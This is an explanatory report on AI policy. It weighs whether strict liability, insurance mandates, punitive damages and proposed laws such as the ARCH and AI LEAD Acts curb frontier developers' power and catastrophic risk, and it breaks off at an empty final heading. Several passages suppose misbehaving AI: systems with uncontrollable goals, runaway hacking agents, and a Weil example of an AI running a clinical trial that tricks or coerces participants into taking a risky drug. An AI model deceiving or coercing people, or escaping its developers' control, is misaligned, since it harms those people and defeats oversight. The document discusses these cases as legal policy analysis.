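# Policy measures aimed at both corporate power and catastrophic AI risk

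## What are the two aims, and how could one policy serve both?

Supporters of certain AI laws and reforms say that a single measure can both curb the power of the companies that build the most capable systems and lower the chance that those systems cause a catastrophe. The proposed measures include strict liability (a duty to pay for harm whether or not the company took care), mandatory risk disclosure, whistleblower protection, seats for workers on company boards, antitrust enforcement, publicly funded AI, and claims based on copyright, data protection and labor law. Lawmakers designed most of these tools for other industries, before modern AI existed. They now have many bills in which they could include such measures. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count over 1,200 AI bills in American state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law.

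### Power and catastrophe

The companies at issue are the frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Corporate power is a company's ability to set prices, terms, technical direction or public policy without an effective check by rivals, workers, courts or voters. By this definition, a very large firm with strong competitors, an organized staff and a real prospect of losing in court has less power than a smaller firm that faces none of these checks. A measure can restore one check without strengthening the others. Antitrust law works through rivals, board seats for workers give workers a say in company decisions, and liability works through courts.

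Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths, crippled infrastructure or loss of human control over AI systems. Such harm could come from misuse (someone uses a model to help design a pathogen), from an accident, or from a system that pursues unintended goals and that its developers cannot stop. A biased hiring tool or a leak of medical records does not count, however badly it hurts the people involved. A law that greatly reduces these everyday harms may therefore do nothing to reduce catastrophic risk.

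Corporate power and catastrophic AI risk overlap in the extreme case. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow Max Weber in defining power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favors, even over the resistance of others. Their extreme case is one in which AI lets a single actor or a small group severely disempower most people, in a way that nobody can later contest or reverse. It would be a catastrophe for either a company or a government to reach that position, so moving power from a company to a ministry does not necessarily make anyone safer. Most corporate power falls far short of this, though, and a small company with few customers could still release a model that helps someone start a pandemic. The overlap is therefore too narrow to show that whatever reduces one problem will reduce the other.

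### Chips, cloud and models in 2026

The companies' power varies between layers of the industry, the lowest of which is chips. Nvidia, the American chip designer, accounted for 83% of the value of AI chips sold in the first quarter of 2026, according to Stead and Hobbs, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) estimates Nvidia's share of AI computing power, rather than sales, at about three-fifths. Nvidia's larger share of sales may well mean that it can charge more than its rivals, although differences in date and method could explain part of the gap.

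Compute means the specialized chips and data centers that train and run AI models, or the amount of calculation they perform. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held roughly a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while all Chinese companies combined held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

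The market for renting cloud services of all kinds, including AI, looks steadier. According to Synergy Research Group figures reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon held 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined share was 61%, down from 62% a year earlier, while the market grew 55% to $168 billion a quarter. Two AI developers entered the top ten for the first time: SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, with 3%, and Anthropic, with 2%.

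The White House is least worried about concentration in the models themselves. In March 2026, Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, told an antitrust conference that "concentration does not seem to be a problem here right now", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He counted at least five frontier labs and said that one lab's model overtakes another's on some benchmark every week.

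This is a fair description of rivalry between models, but a less convincing one of the industry, because the labs are not independent of one another. Google and xAI, two of the labs Baasch presumably had in mind, supply compute to a third, Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute, and Epoch AI names Google, which trains competing models, and Amazon as Anthropic's main suppliers. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

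The number of competing labs may not stay at five either. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20%. But OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year while the world total grew threefold. If the two leaders started from 20% and kept up that pace, their joint share would grow by a third each year, doubling in two and a half years and reaching about 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration and doubts that the growth can continue so long without an economic transformation. Still, it shows how a market with several strong competitors could shrink to two. Even lasting competition among five labs would supply only one of the four checks on corporate power, because it would give workers, courts and voters no more say than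 they have now.

### Do the two concerns compete for attention?

Some critics of the industry distrust pursuing both aims together because they think talk of extreme risk helps the companies. The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, describes the struggle over AI as "a fight about power, not progress". It argues that the public has not widely grasped how the industry's incentives work against ordinary people, partly because the most prominent stories about AI risk concern either existential threats or bias treated as a technical flaw. It considers both often remote from people's material lives. It would rather campaign on data centers that strain local water and power supplies, or on software that uses personal information to set individual prices and wages.

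The largest AI companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that they can slow development together. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call this request "a ruse". On this view, the companies are using talk of safety to get something they want, as well as to distract. But Hanley and Rao do not dismiss safety talks as such, and they propose their own way of structuring them.

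Other people see a single root cause for both problems. A company that races to release a powerful model keeps the profit if all goes well, but strangers bear most of the damage if it does not. Economists call this damage an externality, meaning a cost that an activity imposes on outsiders and that its owner does not pay. On this view, low wages set by an algorithm, pollution in a neighborhood beside a data center and a small chance of mass death all result from the same arrangement, in which many people bear the consequences of decisions made by a few.

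The displacement argument is about attention, and it could be entirely right even if catastrophic risk is high, because companies can exploit a real danger. The root-cause argument explains why profit-seeking firms take too much risk with other people's lives, but a state laboratory or a charity in a hurry might do the same. Problems with the same cause may also need different remedies. Even if both arguments are right, it is still necessary to examine how each particular measure would work.

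### Three ways to serve both aims

One way is to make companies pay for the harm they cause others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer can release a model now or spend $300 million on three more months of testing, which would cut the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The testing would save everyone else an expected $1 billion (a thousandth of $1 trillion), far more than the delay would cost. A developer that would never pay for the disaster would count only the $300 million and release the model now. If it had to pay, and had the money, waiting would be cheaper. The same rule reduces the developer's power, because a court can make it pay for the harm, so it can no longer decide by itself how much danger to impose on others for free.

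Curl and Rozenshtein point out that when compensation comes after the fact, victims bear the losses first and must then go through a slow and uncertain legal process to recover them. They also consider prevention more valuable when the harm is irreversible, as it is in most catastrophes. Liability can help with catastrophes only if the prospect of paying changes what the company does beforehand.

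A policy can also serve both aims by giving outsiders information. Regulators can check fairly easily whether a company submitted a model for review before release. Checking whether its internal practices match its public promises is much harder, so enforcement there depends on audits, investigations and whistleblowers. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research on deterrence which found that the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity. If this holds for AI companies, a disclosure that raises the odds of detection could deter them more than a larger fine would. Sharing information also shifts power directly. The AI Now Institute lists lopsided control over information, along with control of infrastructure, among the ways the industry gathers power. But disclosure does little unless the people who receive the information can act on it, whether by suing, regulating, resigning or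 taking their business elsewhere.

The remaining way is to spread decisions beyond a few executives. Worker seats on boards do this inside the company, while antitrust and public AI do it by creating other organizations that make their own decisions. The safety argument is that people who share the danger of a hasty release but not its full profit are more likely to object to it. Stead and Hobbs suggest this may become more pressing because AI could weaken an informal check on company leaders. Leaders have always had to rely on boards and senior staff, who could refuse to go along, but AI systems loyal to the leaders could do those people's work. The new decision-makers may not be more cautious, however, since employees who own shares may want the launch as badly as the chief executive does.

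### Where the aims pull apart

Safety rules cost money, and much of that cost does not grow with the size of the company. If the required audits and reports cost $15 million a year, they would take 0.05% of revenue at Anthropic, which was running at $30 billion a year by the end of March 2026, according to Epoch AI. They would take half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $30 million. The rule might make both firms safer but leave the larger one with fewer competitors. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, but those developers would then get less oversight.

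Large companies may therefore welcome regulation and try to shape it. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated companies instead of the public, and American officials now commonly suspect AI companies of seeking this. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported in September 2026 that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety rules while also seeking antitrust exemptions. A month later, the Trump administration dismissed the exemption request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. However, a company's motive for supporting a rule is weak evidence about the rule's effect, because a rule that suits a large company can also prevent accidents.

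Competition raises the opposite difficulty. In a race to the bottom, each company cuts back on safety because it expects to lose customers or investors to a rival that does so first, and all of them end up less careful than if they could trust one another. If competition drives such a race, the weekly overtaking that reassured Baasch about market power is a reason to worry. The European Union's antitrust chief disagrees, if the Law360 headline *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* is a fair summary. There is a respectable case for that position. Curl and Rozenshtein note that where there are many developers, one may catch a problem that another missed, and that a mistake by one of many firms is likely to do less damage than one by a dominant firm. They also report the fear of a race to the bottom, and do not choose between the two arguments. Economists have built formal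 models of such races, and some critics propose splitting the companies up by layer, but neither settles whether competition makes AI safer or more dangerous.

Oversight creates a similar conflict. Regulators can watch three developers more closely than thirty, and can more easily get three to agree on a standard. Yet each of those three would hold more power, including power over the regulator. Curl and Rozenshtein cite legal scholar Tim Wu's view that highly concentrated industries gain outsized lobbying strength and capture the agencies meant to restrain them. If Wu is right, a few firms may not stay easy to oversee, because they will in time weaken the regulator.

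### Four questions for any measure

A claim that some policy serves both aims breaks down into four questions:

1. Does the measure lower catastrophic risk?
2. Does it lower corporate power?
3. Through what mechanism does it do either?
4. What does it cost the other aim?

The question about catastrophe is the hardest to answer with evidence, because there is no large set of AI catastrophes to study. The evidence has to come from industries with more frequent accidents, from economic reasoning and from the short record of laws on AI itself. Corporate power is easier to observe, but an assessment has to specify which check on that power a measure strengthens. A law could expose a company to lawsuits while driving its smaller rivals out of business, and a single verdict of "more power" or "less power" would hide that these effects work in opposite directions.

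A measure serves both aims only if a chain of steps leads from it to each of them. A fine for misusing personal data, for example, may be fully deserved and still have no effect on whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Identifying the steps is a useful check because anyone who dislikes large AI companies and also fears their products will be tempted to assume that whatever hurts the companies makes the products safer.

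Asking about a measure's downsides helps identify those that serve one aim but undermine the other. A government that licensed only two developers and inspected them daily might reduce the danger of a race, but it would give those two an enormous advantage. Forcing every developer to publish its models for anyone to copy would weaken the leading developers, but it would also give everyone access to any dangerous abilities the models had.

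## How would strict liability change what an AI developer does?

Under negligence, the usual rule for accidents in American law, a company has to pay for an injury it caused only if the injured person shows that it failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability would make the company pay even if it had taken reasonable care.

### What negligence leaves out

Strict liability differs from negligence mainly in its effect on how much of a risky activity people do, rather than how carefully they do it. The economist Steven Shavell showed this in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), using the example of drivers who may hit pedestrians. Under negligence, a driver who always drives carefully owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so he considers only his own benefit when deciding how far to drive, and he drives too much. Under strict liability, every extra mile adds to the damages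 he can expect to pay, so he drives carefully and also skips trips that are not worth the danger to others. Economists call the amount he drives his activity level, as distinct from his level of care.

But if drivers pay for every accident involving a careful pedestrian, pedestrians have no reason to walk less. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the parties' care and the harm done can get both activity levels right. Strict liability is better when restraining the people who cause the harm matters more than restraining the people who suffer it. This is clearly true of AI catastrophes, since the potential victims of an engineered pandemic can do very little to make one less likely.

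An AI developer's activity level includes whether it trains a more capable model, how soon it releases the model and how many people can use it. Negligence cases seldom consider these choices. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that when an SUV hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was necessary or a smaller car would have done. Suppose a developer has taken every standard precaution, and releasing its model would earn $400 million but cause an expected $600 million of harm to outsiders. Under negligence, it would release the model because it wouldn't be liable for the harm. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $200 million by releasing the model, so it would wait.

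Strict liability also gives developers a reason to take precautions that a court could not easily identify. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a construction firm deciding whether to replace an old crane. If nobody could prove that the firm needed a newer one, a negligence rule gives it little reason to buy one. AI safety has many such cases, because researchers are still working out which precautions are effective. Under a negligence rule, a developer that only has to follow established practice gains nothing in court by inventing a better one.

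### Are frontier models "abnormally dangerous"?

American courts already apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with explosives. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute, sets two main conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

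Whether frontier AI meets the condition about danger depends on how much risk remains after reasonable care, which is disputed. Weil thinks training and releasing systems with unpredictable abilities and uncontrollable goals would qualify. But in a 2024 interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said courts were unlikely to treat any kind of software development this way unless someone persuaded them of the danger.

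The condition that an activity not be in common usage could be an obstacle to holding AI developers strictly liable. Shavell notes that an activity can count as common even if a single company carries it out, provided it is pervasive in the community, as a gas company's pipelines are. Courts have also found operating a dam, transporting hazardous substances and putting on fireworks displays to be common. So although only a few companies train frontier models, a developer could argue that a model much of the public uses every day is more like the gas network than like dynamite. The argument would be weaker for training a model or testing it inside the company. Shavell would abolish the condition because a dangerous activity does more damage when many people engage in it. He also found no other country that restricts strict liability in this way.

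Product liability is less promising, despite its reputation for strictness. It is strict about manufacturing defects, where one item differs from the rest of the production line, but a dangerous model would more likely have a design defect. The plaintiff would then have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which Weil told AXRP comes close to requiring proof of negligence.

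### Weil's proposal

Weil wants legislatures or courts to apply strict liability to harm from frontier AI, but he doesn't think this would be enough. The worst disasters would bankrupt any company and exhaust any insurance policy, and some would leave no working court in which to sue. He therefore also proposes compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages. He was still presenting all three proposals at Harvard in February 2026, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

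The amount of insurance required would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm the model could do. The developer could release the model only after finding an insurer willing to cover that harm at a price the developer could afford, or raising enough capital to cover it without insurance.

Punitive damages would deal with disasters too large to insure. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have gone much worse, the company would pay for both the harm and the larger risk it took. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and tricks or coerces people into taking a risky drug. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing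 $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

Those damages match the full risk only if a lawsuit was nearly certain to follow. If there was just a one-in-ten chance that the deception would come to light, the company could expect to pay only $200 million at the time it decided to deploy. The general formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) can correct for this. One plaintiff's punitive damages, S, are:

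S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate.
- CP is the harm that this plaintiff suffered.
- CT is the total compensable harm that the company's conduct could be expected to cause.
- EP measures how closely the plaintiff's kind of injury is tied to the larger risk. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the larger risk, and 0.2 if they cut the larger risk by only 10%.
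- EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harms.

Because CT is an expected amount, an unlikely accident leads to larger damages when it happens. Weil also suggests that courts could in practice use the harm the system has actually done, which would be easier to measure but would bring back the shortfall in the clinical trial example.

All this would require a considerable change in the law. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award large multiples of the compensation, such as the 200 times in the clinical trial example. There is also no precedent for basing the award on injuries that never happened. Weil thinks state courts have the power to make the change but are unlikely to, and is more hopeful about legislation, which could also put the rule in place before the first accident.

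### A safeguard worth buying

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing a $1 billion accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. A safeguard costing $200 million would halve both probabilities. It would save society an expected $50 million in accidents and $500 million in catastrophes, so the developer ought to buy it.

Whether the company adopts the safeguard depends on how much it would have to pay for an accident. The safeguard lowers the chance of an accident by five percentage points, so on average it saves the company 5% of that amount.

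| Rule | Cost of an accident to the company | Expected saving | Buys the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | $1 billion | $50 million | No |
| Compensation plus $10 billion in punitive damages | $11 billion | $550 million | Yes |
| The same damages, but the company can pay only $3 billion | $3 billion | $150 million | No |

The $10 billion is the expected cost of the catastrophe (0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion) divided by the 10% chance of an accident. With damages at that level, the company's saving equals society's. The catastrophe itself hardly affects the company's decision. A company worth $3 billion would lose everything, but halving a 0.1% chance of that is worth only $1.5 million to it.

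The company needs at least $4 billion at stake before the safeguard pays for itself, since 5% of $4 billion is $200 million. The size of the punitive damages also depends on how often smaller accidents occur. In this example there are 100 accidents for every catastrophe, so the damages for each accident have to cover a hundredth of the catastrophe's cost. With only ten accidents per catastrophe, they would have to be $100 billion each. Weil accepts that his scheme would do little about the most extreme risks if these smaller accidents turned out to be rare.

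### Companies that cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court would award. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant which could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility can lose at most $100 million in a disaster, so it may build a plant it shouldn't and spend too little on safety.

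Shavell also found that this problem is worse under strict liability than under negligence, which counts against Weil's argument. If a court would treat the safeguard as part of reasonable care, then under negligence the company with $3 billion would face a 10% chance of losing it all by skipping the safeguard, an expected cost of $300 million. Buying the safeguard for $200 million would remove the liability entirely, so the company would buy it. Under strict liability, the safeguard would only halve the expected cost, saving $150 million, so the company would not buy it. But negligence has this advantage only if the court knows that a reasonable developer would have bought the safeguard, and in frontier AI there is often no agreed standard to apply.

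Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Trout (2025) in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* An $11 billion judgment would hurt any of the four without bankrupting it, but none could comfortably pay $1 trillion. A small start-up might have almost no assets to lose. Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance for one company at about $20 billion. Existing policies would help little, since Trout finds it all but certain that they exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure.

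Compulsory insurance can make a poorer company behave more like a rich one. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, his expected liability is $1,000. If he has to buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a fair premium of $5,000 up front. Lowering the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would then save him $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected liability without insurance.

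Insurance encourages a developer to be careful only if the insurer can tell how careful the developer is. Otherwise the developer pays the same premium whatever it does, and the policy protects it from the consequences of carelessness. An insurer would need access to the developer's models and security practices, and people who could judge them. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues for a narrow insurance mandate covering catastrophic risks at a few major developers, with one specialized insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers. He would not let a developer meet the requirement by setting up its own insurance subsidiary.

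An insurer that can refuse cover is a new check on corporate power, because it can hold up a release that the chief executive wants. But the insurance requirement falls hardest on companies without much capital. Shavell warns that it can exclude people whose activity would do more good than harm, simply because they can't afford the premium. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, also warns that strict liability could make insurance so expensive that it harms the people it is meant to protect.

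Other proposals would draw money from additional sources. An article in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests making frontier developers share responsibility for catastrophic damages, which would give each a reason to improve its rivals' safety and share its own safety tools. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government insure the largest risks and charge developers a fee for each training run. The government would set the fee by surveying experts and paying them in a way that rewards honest answers. Developers would then pay directly for the risk of catastrophe, even if no smaller accident had occurred.

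### What a court would have to find out

Under strict liability, a plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness but still has to prove that the defendant's system caused the harm. After an engineered outbreak, a victim might have to show that the attacker used a particular model and would have failed without it. Weil replies that AI harms are usually easier to trace than damage from carbon emissions, because a specific system injures specific people. If one company trained the model, another adapted it and a third sold it, the victim could sue all three and, in many states, collect the full amount from any one the court held liable.

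Trout concedes that some harms are too indirect for liability to cover. If one developer publishes a model that helps its competitors catch up, and a rival then rushes out a dangerous system, nobody could plausibly sue the first developer. For much the same reason, he doubts that developers would be liable for many of the harms that arise when large numbers of AI agents interact.

Punitive damages would also require juries to estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. Weil suggests that evaluators use tests of the model to estimate, for each possible route to catastrophe, how likely the model was to be capable of it and, if capable, to take it. Adding up the expected harm across these routes would give a lower bound on N, since the evaluators would miss some. The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it when the company made its decision, without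 treating the accident as something the company should have known about.

Trout expects the results to vary wildly, and suspects that companies would find good lawyers a safer investment than good safety research. Weil replies that regulators also have to estimate the risk, and have to do so earlier, before a failure has revealed anything about the system. He adds that juries don't have to be accurate as long as their estimates aren't consistently too high or too low, because companies respond to the damages they expect on average.

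His point about regulators is convincing, but the one about averages holds only for companies that can pay the highest awards. Suppose a company owes $1 billion in compensation, and half of all juries would add $1 billion in punitive damages while the other half would add $19 billion, so that the average punitive award is the correct $10 billion. If the company can pay at most $11 billion in total, it would pay $2 billion in half the cases and $11 billion in the other half. Its average payment would be $6.5 billion instead of $11 billion. Inconsistent juries would therefore weaken the deterrent, even if they were right on average.

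### Fewer accidents, same catastrophe

A developer might also prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger danger. Suppose a $100 million patch halves the chance of the $1 billion accident but does nothing about the catastrophe. If punitive damages stayed at $10 billion per accident, the patch would save the company $550 million, so the company would buy it.

Weil's formula prevents this by raising the damages as accidents become rarer. If the chance of an accident falls to 5%, punitive damages double to $20 billion, so their expected cost stays at $1 billion. The patch then saves only $50 million in compensation, and the company has no reason to buy it. But higher damages don't affect a company that can pay only $3 billion. The patch saves that company $150 million, so it would buy the patch, which reduces only the number of warnings, instead of the safeguard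 that reduces both risks.

The formula also fails if a company eliminates the smaller accidents altogether, because there is then no case in which to award damages. In the comments on his *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil agreed that liability could push companies to prevent warning shots without doing much to prevent catastrophe. He would have juries give heavy weight to how closely an injury is tied to the larger risk, which EP is meant to measure. This would help juries handle the accidents that reach court, but the threat of damages might also make a company less candid about those that don't.

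### Developers who do not believe in the risk

Liability works through the damages a company expects to pay, so it may not deter one that is sure nothing will go wrong. If the developer in the example puts the chance of an accident at 1% instead of 10%, it will value the safeguard at $55 million and decline to buy it, even if it faces punitive damages and has the money to pay them. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) argues that such optimism is likely among the leading developers, because the companies that most underestimate the danger will tend to move fastest. Economists call this a form of the winner's curse.

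The main reply is compulsory insurance, which would make the insurer's estimate of the risk matter more than the developer's. An insurer that accepted the 10% estimate would charge about $1.1 billion to cover an $11 billion judgment, or $550 million if the developer installed the safeguard. Even a skeptical developer would install it to get the discount. This assumes that insurers would sell that much cover, but Weil told AXRP that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. The law would also have to allow insurance against punitive damages, which some states forbid. Insurers may also charge too little, since they have little data on AI disasters, and Trout acknowledges that critics have found cases in other industries where insurers did so to win customers.

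### The nuclear precedent

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private companies were reluctant to build reactors that might cause enormous damage. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) explains that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made reactor operators strictly liable and combined private insurance with government support. Victims bring their claims against the operator and do not have to work out which supplier was at fault. In return, the law caps what the industry has to pay. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), the cap equals the maximum insurance available to the industry.

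Trout considers this a successful model for AI. Nuclear insurers send specialized engineers to inspect plants, and the operators' joint insurer requires its members to belong to an industry body that also carries out inspections. When one utility ignored that body's warnings, the body took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. This is good evidence that private inspection can restrain powerful managers, but weaker evidence about liability, because the government also regulated the industry strictly. Operators' fees for government cover gave them little reason to take care, since the government based the fees on a plant's maximum power output rather than on how safely the operator ran it.

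Weil rejects the model for frontier AI because of the cap. Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, he argues, so regulators can require it even if the operator doesn't bear the full cost of a disaster. Nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so he wants developers to bear as much of the risk as possible. A low cap has the same effect as a lack of money. If the law limited liability to $3 billion, even a company with $500 billion would decline the safeguard in the example.

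Trout would avoid this by setting the cap well above what developers could pay on their own and requiring insurance up to that level. He doubts that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would only lead them to do less. But doing less is one of the responses strict liability is supposed to produce. If developers don't know how to make a more powerful model safe, training it later, or not at all, may be their best precaution.

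## Which liability laws are on offer, and do they weaken or protect large AI companies?

None of the main liability proposals of 2025 and 2026 includes all three parts of Weil's scheme: strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages for near misses. The closest is a model bill that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published in July 2026 for American states to adopt. Members of Congress have written two bills and a discussion draft, none of which had become law by early December 2026. EU governments have until December 9 to bring a new product liability directive into national law.

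### Strict liability for catastrophes only

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) declares the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous, so plaintiffs would no longer have to persuade a court of this. A frontier developer would be strictly liable for all the catastrophic harm its model caused. Harm is catastrophic if it includes at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries within twelve months count together, so a chatbot that caused 100 separate suicides in a year would meet the threshold.

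The developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted on its own or contrary to its design. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them. The act would impose no liability on passive investors, cloud companies that only supply compute, or businesses that merely use, host or resell the model. Renting chips to Anthropic would not make Amazon liable for a disaster caused by an Anthropic model, even if Anthropic ran out of money.

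The bill's thresholds make liability all-or-nothing. A developer whose model caused $900 million in property damage and no other catastrophic harm would owe nothing under the bill, though victims could still sue for negligence. If the damage reached $1.1 billion, the developer would owe the full amount. Because the bill doesn't require insurance or add damages for near misses, it would apply only to disasters that many developers could not afford to pay for.

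The bill also sets a compute threshold, provisionally 10²⁶ operations. The Future of Life Institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), describes the threshold as applying to the model, but in the bill it applies to the developer. A company that has carried out one training run of that size would therefore be strictly liable for its smaller models too, if they could cause a catastrophe. Strict liability would not apply to a company that reached the same capabilities with less compute.

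### The proposals in Congress

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to bring AI under product liability law. Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, according to his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). Some courts have already begun applying product liability law to AI. In a case about a teenager's suicide, a court allowed a product liability claim against the developer of a chatbot app, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

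The AI LEAD Act covers far more than frontier models. Its text in the Congressional Record (2025) applies to almost any software that helps make predictions or decisions, and to anyone who designs or codes it, with no minimum size. People could sue over financial, reputational and emotional harm as well as physical injury. They would have to prove careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Only the last claim would carry strict liability. A design claim would normally require proof that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, so most of the difficulty Weil sees in existing product liability law would remain.

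That requirement is less surprising given the bill's origins. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* traces part of the bill to a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group of state legislators and businesses. The bill has still drawn criticism from the right. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that it would set back American AI and the economy.

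Hawley's second bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, would extend the federal hacking law to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes its main terms. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

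Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7, 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers when agents cause harm. This matters because a runaway agent may harm people who were never the developer's customers.

The White House also favors liability, but under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former AI adviser David Sacks argue that current liability rules would work better than new ones, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Legal experts told Eastland that the current rules may be too weak, and that few precedents establish how careful a developer must be or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the customer using the system.

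Congress could also block a state ARCH Act. Hujber, writing for the innovation policy group SSTI, says the draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on model development but keep common law remedies. The ARCH Act ties its rule to the state's common law, but a court might well treat it as a law on model development.

### Europe's two directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would still have required victims to show fault, but it would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the fault had led to the harm.

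Several members of the European Parliament now want new liability rules. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss are among those who see gaps in the law after recent incidents with AI agents. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has repeatedly said that the AI Act is enough. The Act lets regulators demand information from developers and fine them, but the fines do not compensate people who were hurt.

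The revised Product Liability Directive does provide compensation. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product, and holds manufacturers strictly liable for defects. If a system is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and loss or corruption of data not used for work. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed this defense. The defense is a serious limitation for frontier AI, where much of the danger comes from abilities and behavior that nobody expected.

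| Law or proposal | Who could be liable | What the victim or government must show, besides causation | Main defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Frontier developers | Harm above a threshold | The developer's contribution was too remote |
| AI LEAD Act | Any developer, and sometimes a business using the system | Carelessness, a broken promise or a dangerous defect | No reasonable alternative design; the danger was obvious; a customer's unforeseen changes caused the harm |
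| Hawley-Murphy bill | Developers and operators of AI agents | For developers, inadequate safeguards and actual or expected knowledge that the agent could hack | The safeguards were reasonable |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, importers and some sellers | A defect, which a court may presume | Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

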